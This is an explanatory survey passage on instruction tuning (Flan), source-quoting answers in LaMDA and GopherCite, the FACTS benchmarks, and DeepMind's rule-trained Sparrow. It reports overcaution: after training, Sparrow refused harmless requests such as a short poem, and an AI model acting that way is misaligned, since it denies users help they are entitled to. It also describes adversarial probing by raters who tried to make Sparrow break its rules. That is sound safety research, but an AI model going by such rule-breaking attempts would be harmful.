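In October 2022 Google applied the method to PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model, with about 30 times as many tasks. The mixture for Flan-PaLM had more than 1,800 tasks from 473 datasets, and the tuned model outperformed PaLM by an average of 9.4 percentage points, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). The tests included exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and especially hard reasoning tasks. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, reported that the tuning used 0.2 percent as much computation as PaLM's pre-training. They also found that the untuned PaLM sometimes repeated the user's input instead of responding to it, and that tuning reduced such errors.

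Google published the data as the Flan Collection, along with Flan-T5, a series of tuned T5 models that anyone could download. Longpre and colleagues used a version with 3 billion parameters to test which parts of the training method mattered. The same T5 network scored 41.4 percent on MMLU after training on the 2021 FLAN data and 50.3 percent after training on the new collection, slightly above the 49.1 percent of OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model from Meta with 175 billion parameters.

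The larger number of tasks was only part of the reason. The new mixture included both few-shot and zero-shot prompts, and making as little as 5 percent of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot results, although the team had expected a trade-off between the two. Reversing tasks, by giving the model an answer and asking for the question, mattered more than it had seemed to in 2021. The MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7 percent without these examples, and to 45.4 percent without the weights that balanced the data sources.

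### Keeping the ability to reason

The Flan-PaLM mixture also contained worked reasoning, known as chain-of-thought data. For a question asking what four tickets cost at £8 each with £3 off the total, the target in an ordinary dataset is just "29", while a chain-of-thought target includes the steps, for example: "Four tickets cost 32 pounds. Taking off 3 leaves 29."

To measure the value of these worked examples, Longpre and colleagues started from an equal mixture of six data sources and left out one source at a time. Without the worked examples, the average score on five sets of mathematical and common-sense problems fell from 41.4 to 29.1 percent. Leaving out any other source changed that average by less than 3 points. The MMLU score fell only from 47.3 to 46.8, so a developer who looked only at exam results could miss the damage. The problem-solving scores probably fell because nearly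 all the remaining examples go straight from a question to a short answer, so the model learns to do the same with problems that need several steps.

Although Flan-PaLM's training included worked reasoning, the model sometimes scored higher when it answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. Yi Tay, who worked on Flan-PaLM, observed in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* that this was true of the 62-billion-parameter version on MMLU and the hard reasoning tasks. It was sometimes true of the largest version as well.

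### Academic tasks and what users ask for

Researchers built most of these datasets so that a program could mark the answers, which favours short answers. In the Flan Collection, 120 million of the 396 million examples have one-token answers, according to *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025). Tay described Flan as tuning on "academic tasks for academic tasks", but added that it also improved open-ended writing.

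OpenAI compared this kind of data with human-written demonstrations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to varied prompts and ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the contractors' answers and another on about a million examples from the 2021 FLAN data. On requests from OpenAI's customers, raters scored the FLAN copy higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, and lower than the copy trained on demonstrations. InstructGPT, which was trained on demonstrations and then with RLHF, won 78 percent of direct comparisons with the FLAN copy.

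The test favoured OpenAI's own data because the training and test prompts came from users of the same service, though not from the same customers. Using real users' prompts also made the test informative about dialogue agents, which have to handle whatever their users send. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of the customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. OpenAI did not test the broader 2022 collection, which might have done better.

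*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6 percent of a set of US medical licensing questions, more than 17 points above the previous best result. But when people evaluated its responses to medical questions, they found serious gaps. The researchers then lightly tuned the model on a few example answers to produce Med-PaLM, whose answers were better but still inferior to clinicians'. The improvement from so few examples suggests that Flan-PaLM already had much of the medical knowledge but lacked practice in presenting it to people.

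A larger mixture of academic tasks would not remove the main limitation. If a user asks for a short birthday message to a colleague, a warm message and a flat one both follow the instruction, and nothing in a translation or inference dataset indicates which one people would prefer. Demonstrations give some indication, because a person chose to write them that way, but comparing the two messages directly requires preference data.

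Longpre and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback had lost some ability on traditional language tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the most broadly capable model would combine human feedback with data from those tasks. Newer instruction sets, such as Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, are designed specifically to train helpful assistants.

Google's later work kept parts of the approach. DeepMind phrased the inputs to Sparrow's rule classifier in a similar instruction style. Longpre and colleagues expected human feedback to build on instruction tuning rather than replace it, and Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 in that order, with instruction tuning first.

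## Backing answers with sources in LaMDA and GopherCite

A model trained by instruction tuning to answer questions can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so users have to check its answers. In early 2022 Google's two laboratories published different ways to make checking easier. Google Research trained LaMDA to look up its claims and link to the pages it used. DeepMind trained GopherCite, a version of its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, to quote a passage in support of each answer.

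Both teams measured whether a source supports a claim, which is easier to judge than whether the claim is true. A source can support a false claim if it is wrong, meant as a joke or out of date. A web page from late 2017 that gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 supports the claim that he is 31, but by 2022 the claim was false. Thoppilan and colleagues accept that grounding a reply in known sources does not guarantee its accuracy, but it lets a reader judge the claim by the reliability of its source.

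### Three measures with different denominators

The LaMDA team defined three percentages:

- **Groundedness** is the share of replies with claims about the external world whose claims authoritative sources can support.
- **Informativeness** counts the same supported replies as a share of all replies.
- **Citation accuracy** is the share of replies with explicit claims about the world that give the URLs of their sources. It leaves out well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs.

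Suppose a chatbot writes these ten replies:

| Kind of reply | Replies | Supported by a source | Giving a URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim about the world ("That's a great idea") | 4 | – | – |
| Well-known fact ("Horses have four legs") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other claims about the world | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Sources support five of the six replies that make claims, so groundedness is 83 percent. Those five are half of all the replies, so informativeness is 50 percent. Three of the five replies that need a URL have one, so citation accuracy is 60 percent. A chatbot that rarely makes factual claims can score well on groundedness and badly on informativeness. Citation accuracy depends on whether a reply gives a URL, and its definition does not require checking that the page supports the claim.

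LaMDA's claims about historical people needed a source, but its claims about an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week, did not.

### How LaMDA looks things up

To collect training examples, crowdworkers steered 4,000 conversations towards factual subjects. If three of them knew a claim to be true, the team treated it as common knowledge. Otherwise, the crowdworkers recorded the searches they would use to investigate it, then edited LaMDA's reply to fit the results and added URLs for anything taken from the open web. In a further 9,000 turns, crowdworkers marked the model's own queries and edits as correct or incorrect.

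LaMDA's toolset consists of a calculator, a translator and a search system. It takes a single line of text, tries it on all three and joins the results, so the model doesn't have to choose a tool. For example, the calculator returns 7856 for "135+7721" but nothing for a question about Nadal's age, for which the search system returns 35.

The same network writes the first draft, the queries and the final reply:

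1. It drafts a reply from the conversation alone.
2. It reads the conversation and the draft, then writes either a query or a reply. The first word marks the text as meant for the toolset or for the user.
3. If the text is a query, the toolset runs it and returns a snippet, which the network reads along with everything before it.
4. The network then writes another query or a revised reply. The loop ends when it addresses the user.

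A limit on the number of queries prevents the loop from running forever. Developers can change the limit, which was four in the following example from Thoppilan and colleagues.

A user asked what LaMDA thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. LaMDA's draft reply praised her work and added the plausible-sounding claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names and received a snippet from a gallery's website about how late in life her career began. It repeated the query and received the second-ranked snippet, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply left out Miró, called Gascoigne's life inspiring, mentioned her flower arranging and linked to the gallery's page.

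LaMDA replaced the claim about Miró because its search found nothing to support it, though neither snippet contradicted it. Replacing unsupported claims is a sensible rule for a chatbot, but it would remove true claims that a short search misses. The revised reply was also less responsive, since it no longer gave any opinion of the sculptures.

LaMDA could search for information, but in a test on 784 conversation turns, 73.2 percent of its replies with factual claims had support, a measure called groundedness, and its citation accuracy was 65 percent. It was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but far less informative than crowdworkers with them. When LaMDA played Mount Everest, about 30 percent of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source, and about 7 percent of its music recommendations had a broken link. Thoppilan and colleagues say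 their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

### Quotes that the model cannot invent

A bare URL leaves most of the checking to the user, so Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had GopherCite show the exact passage it used as evidence. Its search was simpler than LaMDA's because it passed the user's question to Google Search unchanged. But it received up to 4,096 tokens of each result, while LaMDA received snippets of a sentence or two.

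GopherCite writes its answer as a single string with three parts separated by punctuation marks: a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page. In its answer to a question about where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, the claim was that they originated in western Asia, the page title was "The History and Domestication of Goats", and the quote was a sentence about the wild bezoar ibex of that region.

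A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the parts matters. Leaving out the title for simplicity, the probability of the string is

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quote} \mid q, d) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, d)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{claim}, q, d),$$

where $q$ is the question and $d$ the retrieved pages. The model writes the claim first and then finds a quote to fit it. The quote may be good evidence for the claim, but it does not necessarily show why the model made the claim, and Menick and colleagues do not say that it does.

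GopherCite uses constrained sampling to ensure that its quotes match the source word for word. While the model writes a quote, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage from the retrieved page. If the quote so far is "adapted from the wild bezoar", the next word must be the one that follows on the page, even if the network gives another word a higher probability. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75 percent of the time.

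Invented quotations remain a practical problem. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A system that can quote only from documents it has retrieved would not invent quotations, but it could still choose an irrelevant passage.

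### Training GopherCite to choose good evidence

DeepMind had no suitable dataset of answers with supporting quotes. An early attempt to build one from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, produced poor models whose answers lacked variety. The team prompted Gopher with a few examples to generate tens of thousands of candidates, rather than paying people to write them. Contractors picked out the good ones, which gave a first training set of about 5,000.

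Supervised fine-tuning on this material lasted only 60 steps of 128 examples each. The team wanted the model to learn the format while keeping its general abilities and the variety of its answers. Variety is useful for reranking because choosing among 64 nearly identical answers would bring little improvement.

Raters then compared pairs of answers. Before choosing the better one, they judged each answer on two points:

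- **Plausible:** would this be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation?
- **Supported:** is the quote enough to convince you that the whole answer is true?

An answer can pass only one of the two tests, plausibility and support. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said the same. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it does not explain anything. When asked for the date of an event in a poem, GopherCite gave a precise date, which was plausible but not supported because the lines it quoted contain no date.

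DeepMind kept only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85 percent of a set of test comparisons. It then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on their choices within 33,242 pairs of answers. The model's input was the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page, so its scores were based on what a user would see. It learned to predict which answer raters preferred and whether a single answer was both supported and plausible.

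The team used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, and for reranking candidate answers that GopherCite had generated from different search results. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible. The ELI5 questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and need longer explanations than the questions in Natural Questions.

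| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |

The two main results, 80 and 67 percent, come from differently trained versions of GopherCite. Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning did, and combining them helped only on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning made the answers less varied and used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. But the tests had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about seven points, so the differences between the reranked versions are uncertain.

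Both test sets were also filtered subsets. For ELI5, the team kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, which made them better posed and easier to answer from a source. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to those Reddit answers 43 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On Natural Questions, the dataset's own answers and evidence passed the raters' test 83.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than GopherCite's did.

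### Declining the least certain questions

Because even the best of 64 candidate answers may be poor, GopherCite could reply "I don't know" when its highest reward score fell below a threshold. Declining just under a third of the questions raised the share of good answers among those it answered from 80 to 90 percent on Natural Questions and from 67 to 80 percent on ELI5. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

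To gain this reliability, GopherCite had to withhold some good answers. Out of 100 questions like those in Natural Questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it attempted them all. If it attempted only 70 and got 90 percent right, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, avoiding 13 bad answers but withholding 17 good ones. That trade is a poor one for trivia but sensible for medical questions, where a confident mistake could do harm.

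GopherCite's reward model was trained on yes-or-no judgements of individual answers as well as comparisons, which may explain why a single threshold worked for many different questions.

### Supported answers that are false

DeepMind also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers based on myths, slogans or fiction. Raters found 59.3 percent of its answers supported and plausible. When they compared the claims, without the quotes, to the dataset's reference answers, they judged only 22.2 percent both truthful and informative. Gopher without search scored almost the same, 21.2 percent. GopherCite's answers were informative more often than Gopher's but truthful less often (22.4 percent compared with 31.0 percent), partly because GopherCite always tried to answer in this test.

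When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments showed they knew such claims were not literally true, but their instructions had not covered metaphor or fiction.

Clearer instructions would fix only part of the problem. A system that must quote its evidence can't support a true answer if no source states it, and hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Such a system does better with myths that published sources debunk. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article on the subject.

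Some true claims have no single quotable source. To support the statement that no US president was an AI researcher, a system would have to check the occupation of every president. Quotes can also be selective. A passage from a real study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that other researchers failed to replicate the study. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model search for evidence against the claim, as in a debate.

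### What the reader still has to check

LaMDA could also correct a claim without showing where the correction came from. Its calculator and direct search answers, such as Nadal's age, came without URLs, so the reader had to trust the system or repeat the search. This is probably good enough for a question like the time in California, because the answer is easy to check elsewhere.

A link allows a thorough check but takes the most effort, because the reader has to open the page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. The reader can also see who wrote the page and read the text around the passage, which would quickly reveal the problem with the *Fahrenheit 451* answer.

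With a quote, checking an answer only requires comparing two short pieces of text. This saves time for both users and raters, so it suited DeepMind's plan to learn from thousands of human judgements. However, the reader sees only what the model selected. A quote is the most useful of the three for a simple fact, but a disputed claim also needs a link, since the omitted context may matter more than the quoted sentence. DeepMind kept quoted evidence in Sparrow, where it supported the answers to factual questions 78 percent of the time.

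### Search in Gemini and the FACTS tests

Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 with native tool use, which lets the model call tools such as Google Search while it works on an answer. Much as in LaMDA, the model writes a query, a program runs it, and the results become part of the text the model reads next. Search remains part of newer models. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report on Neon's November launch, lists fact-checking through Google Search and Google Maps among Neon's functions, along with running code and searching files.

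Google's evaluation of Gemini 1.0 measured factual errors separately from faithfulness to a supplied text. Google DeepMind (2024) then launched FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 requests for long answers based on a supplied document. Judge models first check whether a response answers the request, then whether the document supports the response. The first check stops a model from scoring well with safe but unhelpful answers, much as the informativeness metric did for LaMDA.

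A year later, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) added three tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. FACTS Search gives every model the same web search tool, FACTS Parametric tests memory without tools, and FACTS Multimodal uses questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four test scores, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
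| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |

Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test, but its grounding score was about five points lower, a difference larger than the margins of error. A model can therefore get better at finding the right answer on the web while getting worse at keeping to a document.

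The search questions are harder than those LaMDA could handle. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, which requires finding the creator, then the films, then their dates. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question. Cheng and colleagues removed questions whose answers were likely to change within five years, which would exclude a question about Nadal's age, so the test leaves out one of the main reasons for searching.

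The models still differ in how often they decline to answer. In the search test, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4 percent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9 percent. Of the questions they attempted, Gemini answered 87.6 percent correctly and Claude 88.2 percent. Gemini therefore gave more correct answers overall, but also slightly more wrong ones. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, guessing is the best strategy when the main score is accuracy, since "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might rank the models differently.

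Google wrote these tests and used Gemini models as judges for the search and memory questions, which could favour its own models. For the memory test, a mixed panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking as Gemini alone. The team discarded search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which may even have disadvantaged Gemini.

By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the public FACTS leaderboard with 67.7 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks. This was lower than Cheng and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2 percent, and that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro led on questions about images with only 46.9 percent.

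Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that frontier models encode nearly all facts but fail to recall many of them, which suggests that many errors come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge. If so, a search can help even when the answer is already in the model's parameters.

These FACTS results predate Gemini 4. On a different benchmark, AA-Omniscience, Voss reports a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. Without that condition, a model could avoid nearly all hallucinations by declining nearly every question. 凤凰网 reported that Neon then achieved the lowest rate so far in Google's internal tests on its coding platform, Antigravity.

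## Training against written rules in Sparrow

A quoted source can support an answer that a dialogue agent still shouldn't give. For example, many web pages could support a guess about why a user's eye is sore, but DeepMind did not want its chatbot to act as a doctor. For Sparrow, its September 2022 dialogue agent, DeepMind therefore combined GopherCite-style evidence with written rules and a model that judged whether Sparrow had followed each rule.

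### Three goals and 23 rules

DeepMind wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. Those words are too broad to guide a rater. Raters may disagree about whether a joke about lawyers is harmful, and developers can't tell from a "harmful" label what went wrong. Glaese and colleagues split the goals into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

| Goal | Rules | Examples |
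|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 12 | No threats; no stereotypes; no pretending to have a body; no claims to have feelings or opinions |
| Correct | 7 | No specific legal advice, though general questions about the law are fine; no claims to have acted in the real world, such as by sending an email |
| Helpful | 4 | Stay on topic; don't repeat yourself unnecessarily |

DeepMind based most of the helpfulness rules on common mistakes made by its starting model, a prompted version of Chinchilla. That model rarely said anything harmful unless someone provoked it, so the team drew the harm rules from research into abusive language and the risks of language models. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The team did not try to make the list of rules complete.

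LaMDA's raters had judged replies against a similar list of rules, but Google merged their answers into a single safety label. DeepMind kept Sparrow's rules separate in both training and testing.

### Two tasks for the raters

In the first task, raters chose the best of several continuations of a conversation, which was then added to the conversation. A model also wrote the user's turns, and raters chose among its versions of each, so the data covered good questions as well as good answers. DeepMind trained on about 73,000 comparisons, including 23,412 from GopherCite.

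The second task was adversarial probing. A rater received one rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The rater then scored whether Sparrow had followed the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to two labels. It collected 14,576 such conversations.

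Assigning a rule let the team direct people towards problems for which it had little data and limit how much abuse they had to read. Raters could skip any rule, and DeepMind set budgets for sensitive topics. These limits left the data uneven, with 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings and only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. In 2.3 percent of 533 surveys, people reported that probing had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language.

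### A model that reads the rule

The two tasks trained two kinds of reward model. The preference model's scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Comparisons show only these gaps, so DeepMind also let raters mark every option as bad. When they did, training treated an imaginary reply with a score of zero as the winner.

The rule model reads a conversation and then a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, quoted in full. It answers Yes or No, and the probability of Yes is the conversation's score for that rule. A single network can therefore judge all 23 rules. Because the rule comes near the end of the text, the program processes the conversation once and then adds a few words for each rule, so checking 23 rules takes only a little more computation than checking one.

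### Combining the scores

For the four of its eight candidate replies that use a search, Sparrow writes two queries, takes two results for each query, and bases one reply on each result. The user sees the reply with the highest combined score, so this ranking also determines whether the user sees any evidence. The formula is

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\text{AVG}(R_{pr})}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n},$$

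where $R_{pr}$ is the reply's preference score, $\text{AVG}(R_{pr})$ is the average preference score on a set of validation data, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor converts the preference score to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average reply. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

Suppose a user describes a rash. Reply A names a disease and recommends a cream, and reply B gives general information and suggests seeing a doctor. Raters like A's directness, so its preference score is one point above average. A scores 0.95 on every rule except the medical one, where it scores only 0.2. B has an average preference score and scores 0.95 on every rule.

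| Number of rules | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.731 × 0.565 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | B |
| 23 | 0.731 × 0.888 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | A |

Both replies are the same in the two rows, but the extra rules, all of which A follows, dilute its one violation. A overtakes B once there are five rules. With 23 rules, B would win only if A's score on the medical rule fell below about 0.00015, which would require near certainty from the rule model.

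Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would keep B ahead however many rules there were. Multiplying the scores without taking the root would also keep B ahead, but small doubts would compound. A reply that scored 0.90 on each of the 23 rules would get less than a third of the overall rule score of a reply that scored 0.95 on each, even though neither clearly breaks a rule.

Overlapping rules reduce the dilution. B would win if six of A's 23 rule scores fell to 0.2, and a racist insult could plausibly break six rules at once: those on insults, identity attacks, hate, stereotypes, microaggressions and general harm. Medical advice would probably break only one or two. The formula is therefore most lenient towards violations that only one rule covers.

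### Learning by talking to itself

DeepMind also used both kinds of reward model for reinforcement learning, with the advantage actor-critic (A2C) algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the model that predicts the reward before a reply is finished.

Training conversations began with a question from the ELI5 dataset, part of a conversation between a person and the model, or a hostile question written by another model, Chinchilla. The team prompted Chinchilla to list, for example, "medical" or "sexual" questions to ask an AI. Sparrow then continued the conversation by self-play, writing the user's turns and the search queries as well as its own replies. Each acceptable statement became part of the context for a later one, up to 12 statements.

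The reward for a reply was its preference score plus the mean of its rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. Averaging has the same drawback as in reranking, since each rule makes up only 1/23 of the mean. User turns received no rule score, which makes sense because real users have bodies and opinions. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 kept the policy close to the supervised model it started from.

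Five models shared Chinchilla's lower layers during this training: the policy, the model it started from, two preference models and the rule model. Sharing these layers cut the total parameter count from 350 billion to roughly 126 billion.

### What the training achieved

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. DeepMind's original prompted model broke rules about three times as often, according to the company's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The 8 percent figure covers 18 of the rules and leaves out the general rule against harm and the four on helpfulness. It also depends on the skill and persistence of paid raters, so it doesn't predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

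For factual questions, raters also applied GopherCite's two tests, plausibility and support:

| Version | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 61% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% |

Reranking contributed much of this improvement, and Sparrow's lead over the supervised version is within the margin of error. The percentages cover only replies that came with evidence. Sparrow gave evidence on 84 percent of the turns where raters wanted it, so it gave a supported answer on about 66 percent of those turns. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, members of the team judged around 80 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

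Other experiments separated the effects of the rewards and the training conversations. When the team trained a model only to please raters, the raters liked its replies much more, but it broke rules more often. Adding either hostile conversations or rule scores to the training reduced the violations. The model trained with both broke the fewest rules, and raters still clearly preferred it to prompted Chinchilla.

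The training also made Sparrow refuse requests it had no reason to refuse. When asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it replied that it was "not creative at all". When asked what the lines on "your palm" mean, it explained that it had no body. Its score on the MMLU exam questions did not change significantly, so that benchmark did not reveal the problem.

### Specific rules compared with a general one

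To test whether the detailed list of rules was useful, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. Raters tried to make the model break a specific rule in half of the conversations and only a general rule against harmful statements in the other half, though the instructions for the general rule listed the specific rules as examples. Raters were better at causing a particular violation when told to aim for it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few raters thought to try otherwise.

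Specific rules also made raters more consistent. Two people rated each conversation again, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether it broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule.

The team then trained two classifiers on the same few hundred conversations to detect whether any rule had been broken. The first took each rule as input and gave the highest risk it found across the rules, while the second gave a single overall judgement. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe conversation. The first classifier scored 0.85 and the second 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the first did better with half the data than the second did with all of it.

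The two models differed in format as well as in whether they were given the rules. The model given the rules answered a question in words, a format close to its pre-training, while the general classifier had a newly added output layer. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the format rather than the rules.

The general rule helped raters find harms that no specific rule covered in 19 of 566 conversations. Five of these involved advice on killing or poisoning people, and three involved advice on suicide methods. A longer list of rules would help, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical result that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible goal. A general rule is therefore a sensible addition, even though people apply it less consistently.

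### Rules that did not improve

Training did not reduce violations of five rules, those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind suggested three reasons.

Web searches often returned convincing support for replies that broke a rule, which made those replies look more trustworthy. When a user who had been slapped asked whether it was assault, Sparrow said yes based on a web page. When another user insisted that women can't park, Sparrow cited an article reporting that men are "officially better" at parking.

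DeepMind also pointed to a lack of data, because it had limited the raters' exposure to harmful conversations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the team collected more ratings for medical advice (1,168) than for conspiracy theories (734) or sexual aggression (284), and neither of the last two is among the five failures.

The remaining reason was that many people who compared replies had never seen the rules. A rater who didn't know that Sparrow must not give medical advice could easily choose the reply with a confident diagnosis. The preference model would then reward what the rule model penalised, and because the rule score was averaged over 23 rules, the preference score could often outweigh the penalty for breaking one. This dilution may have contributed to the failures on medical and legal advice, but DeepMind did not test other ways of combining the scores.

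### Bias across many replies

A rule model evaluates one conversation at a time, so it can miss harms that are visible only across many. For example, an agent could obey the rule on stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. DeepMind calls these distributional harms and found that Sparrow's training could make them worse.

It measured them with questions such as who "she" is in "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car." The mechanic is the right answer, and a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the customer. The bias score is

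$$s = 2 \cdot \frac{M_{SR}}{M_{SR} + M_{SC}} - 1,$$

where $M_{SR}$ counts answers that reinforce a stereotype and $M_{SC}$ counts answers that challenge one. An even balance gives 0, and a model that always follows the stereotype scores 1. On a dataset of such sentences called Winogender, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

The results were clearer on BBQ, a dataset of short stories about people from different groups. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is "I don't know". For these, researchers multiply $s$ by the share the model gets wrong, because biased guesses do more harm when they happen often. The average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

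On the same questions, accuracy fell from 87 to 65 percent, mainly because the model answered "I don't know" less often. Dividing the bias scores by the error rates gives about 0.38 before reinforcement learning and 0.29 after it. The model's guesses were therefore no more stereotyped than before, but it made nearly three times as many. None of the 23 rules directly discouraged such guesses. The rule against unsupported assumptions covered assumptions about the user but not about other people in the conversation.

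In this test the model saw five solved examples before each question. Without them, the prompted model declined to answer any BBQ question, so ordinary users might have seen less of this bias.

### Who should write the rules

DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules, drawing on published research and expert advice. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, said this would not be good enough for a finished product. "It can't just be DeepMind researchers deciding what the rules are", he said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. DeepMind wanted policymakers, social scientists and ethicists to contribute, as well as users and the people the rules affect.

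Who should write a rule depends on its subject. Doctors and lawyers are well placed to say where general information ends and medical or legal advice begins, but people who have been targets of insults and microaggressions know more than they do about what counts as one.

The raters also partly determine what a rule means, because the rule model learns from their judgements. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and held a degree, and 81 percent were white. Their agreement about microaggressions was low. Even if a diverse committee wrote a good rule on the subject, the model could still reflect the views of a narrow group of raters.

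Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist, told VentureBeat that fixed rules go out of date and cannot cover every case. He preferred systems that learn and adjust their own rules. Irving proposed to handle the problem of scale with a hierarchy of a few high-level rules and many details about particular cases. Rules that a system adjusts itself would be harder for outsiders to check. Glaese and colleagues warn that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and they therefore ask who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them.

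Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the principles behind its Constitutional AI method, so outsiders can criticize them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) notes that people can read and inspect the principles, but still calls the method "private" because a company chooses them.

### From human ratings to AI graders

Constitutional AI kept the written principles but replaced much of the human feedback with judgements by an AI model, which made it easier to test different principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that their largest models became harmless assistants after training on one general principle. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, which agrees with DeepMind's results. A general principle also leaves more for the model to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026)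 points out that the model interprets a phrase such as "good for humanity" according to its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others.

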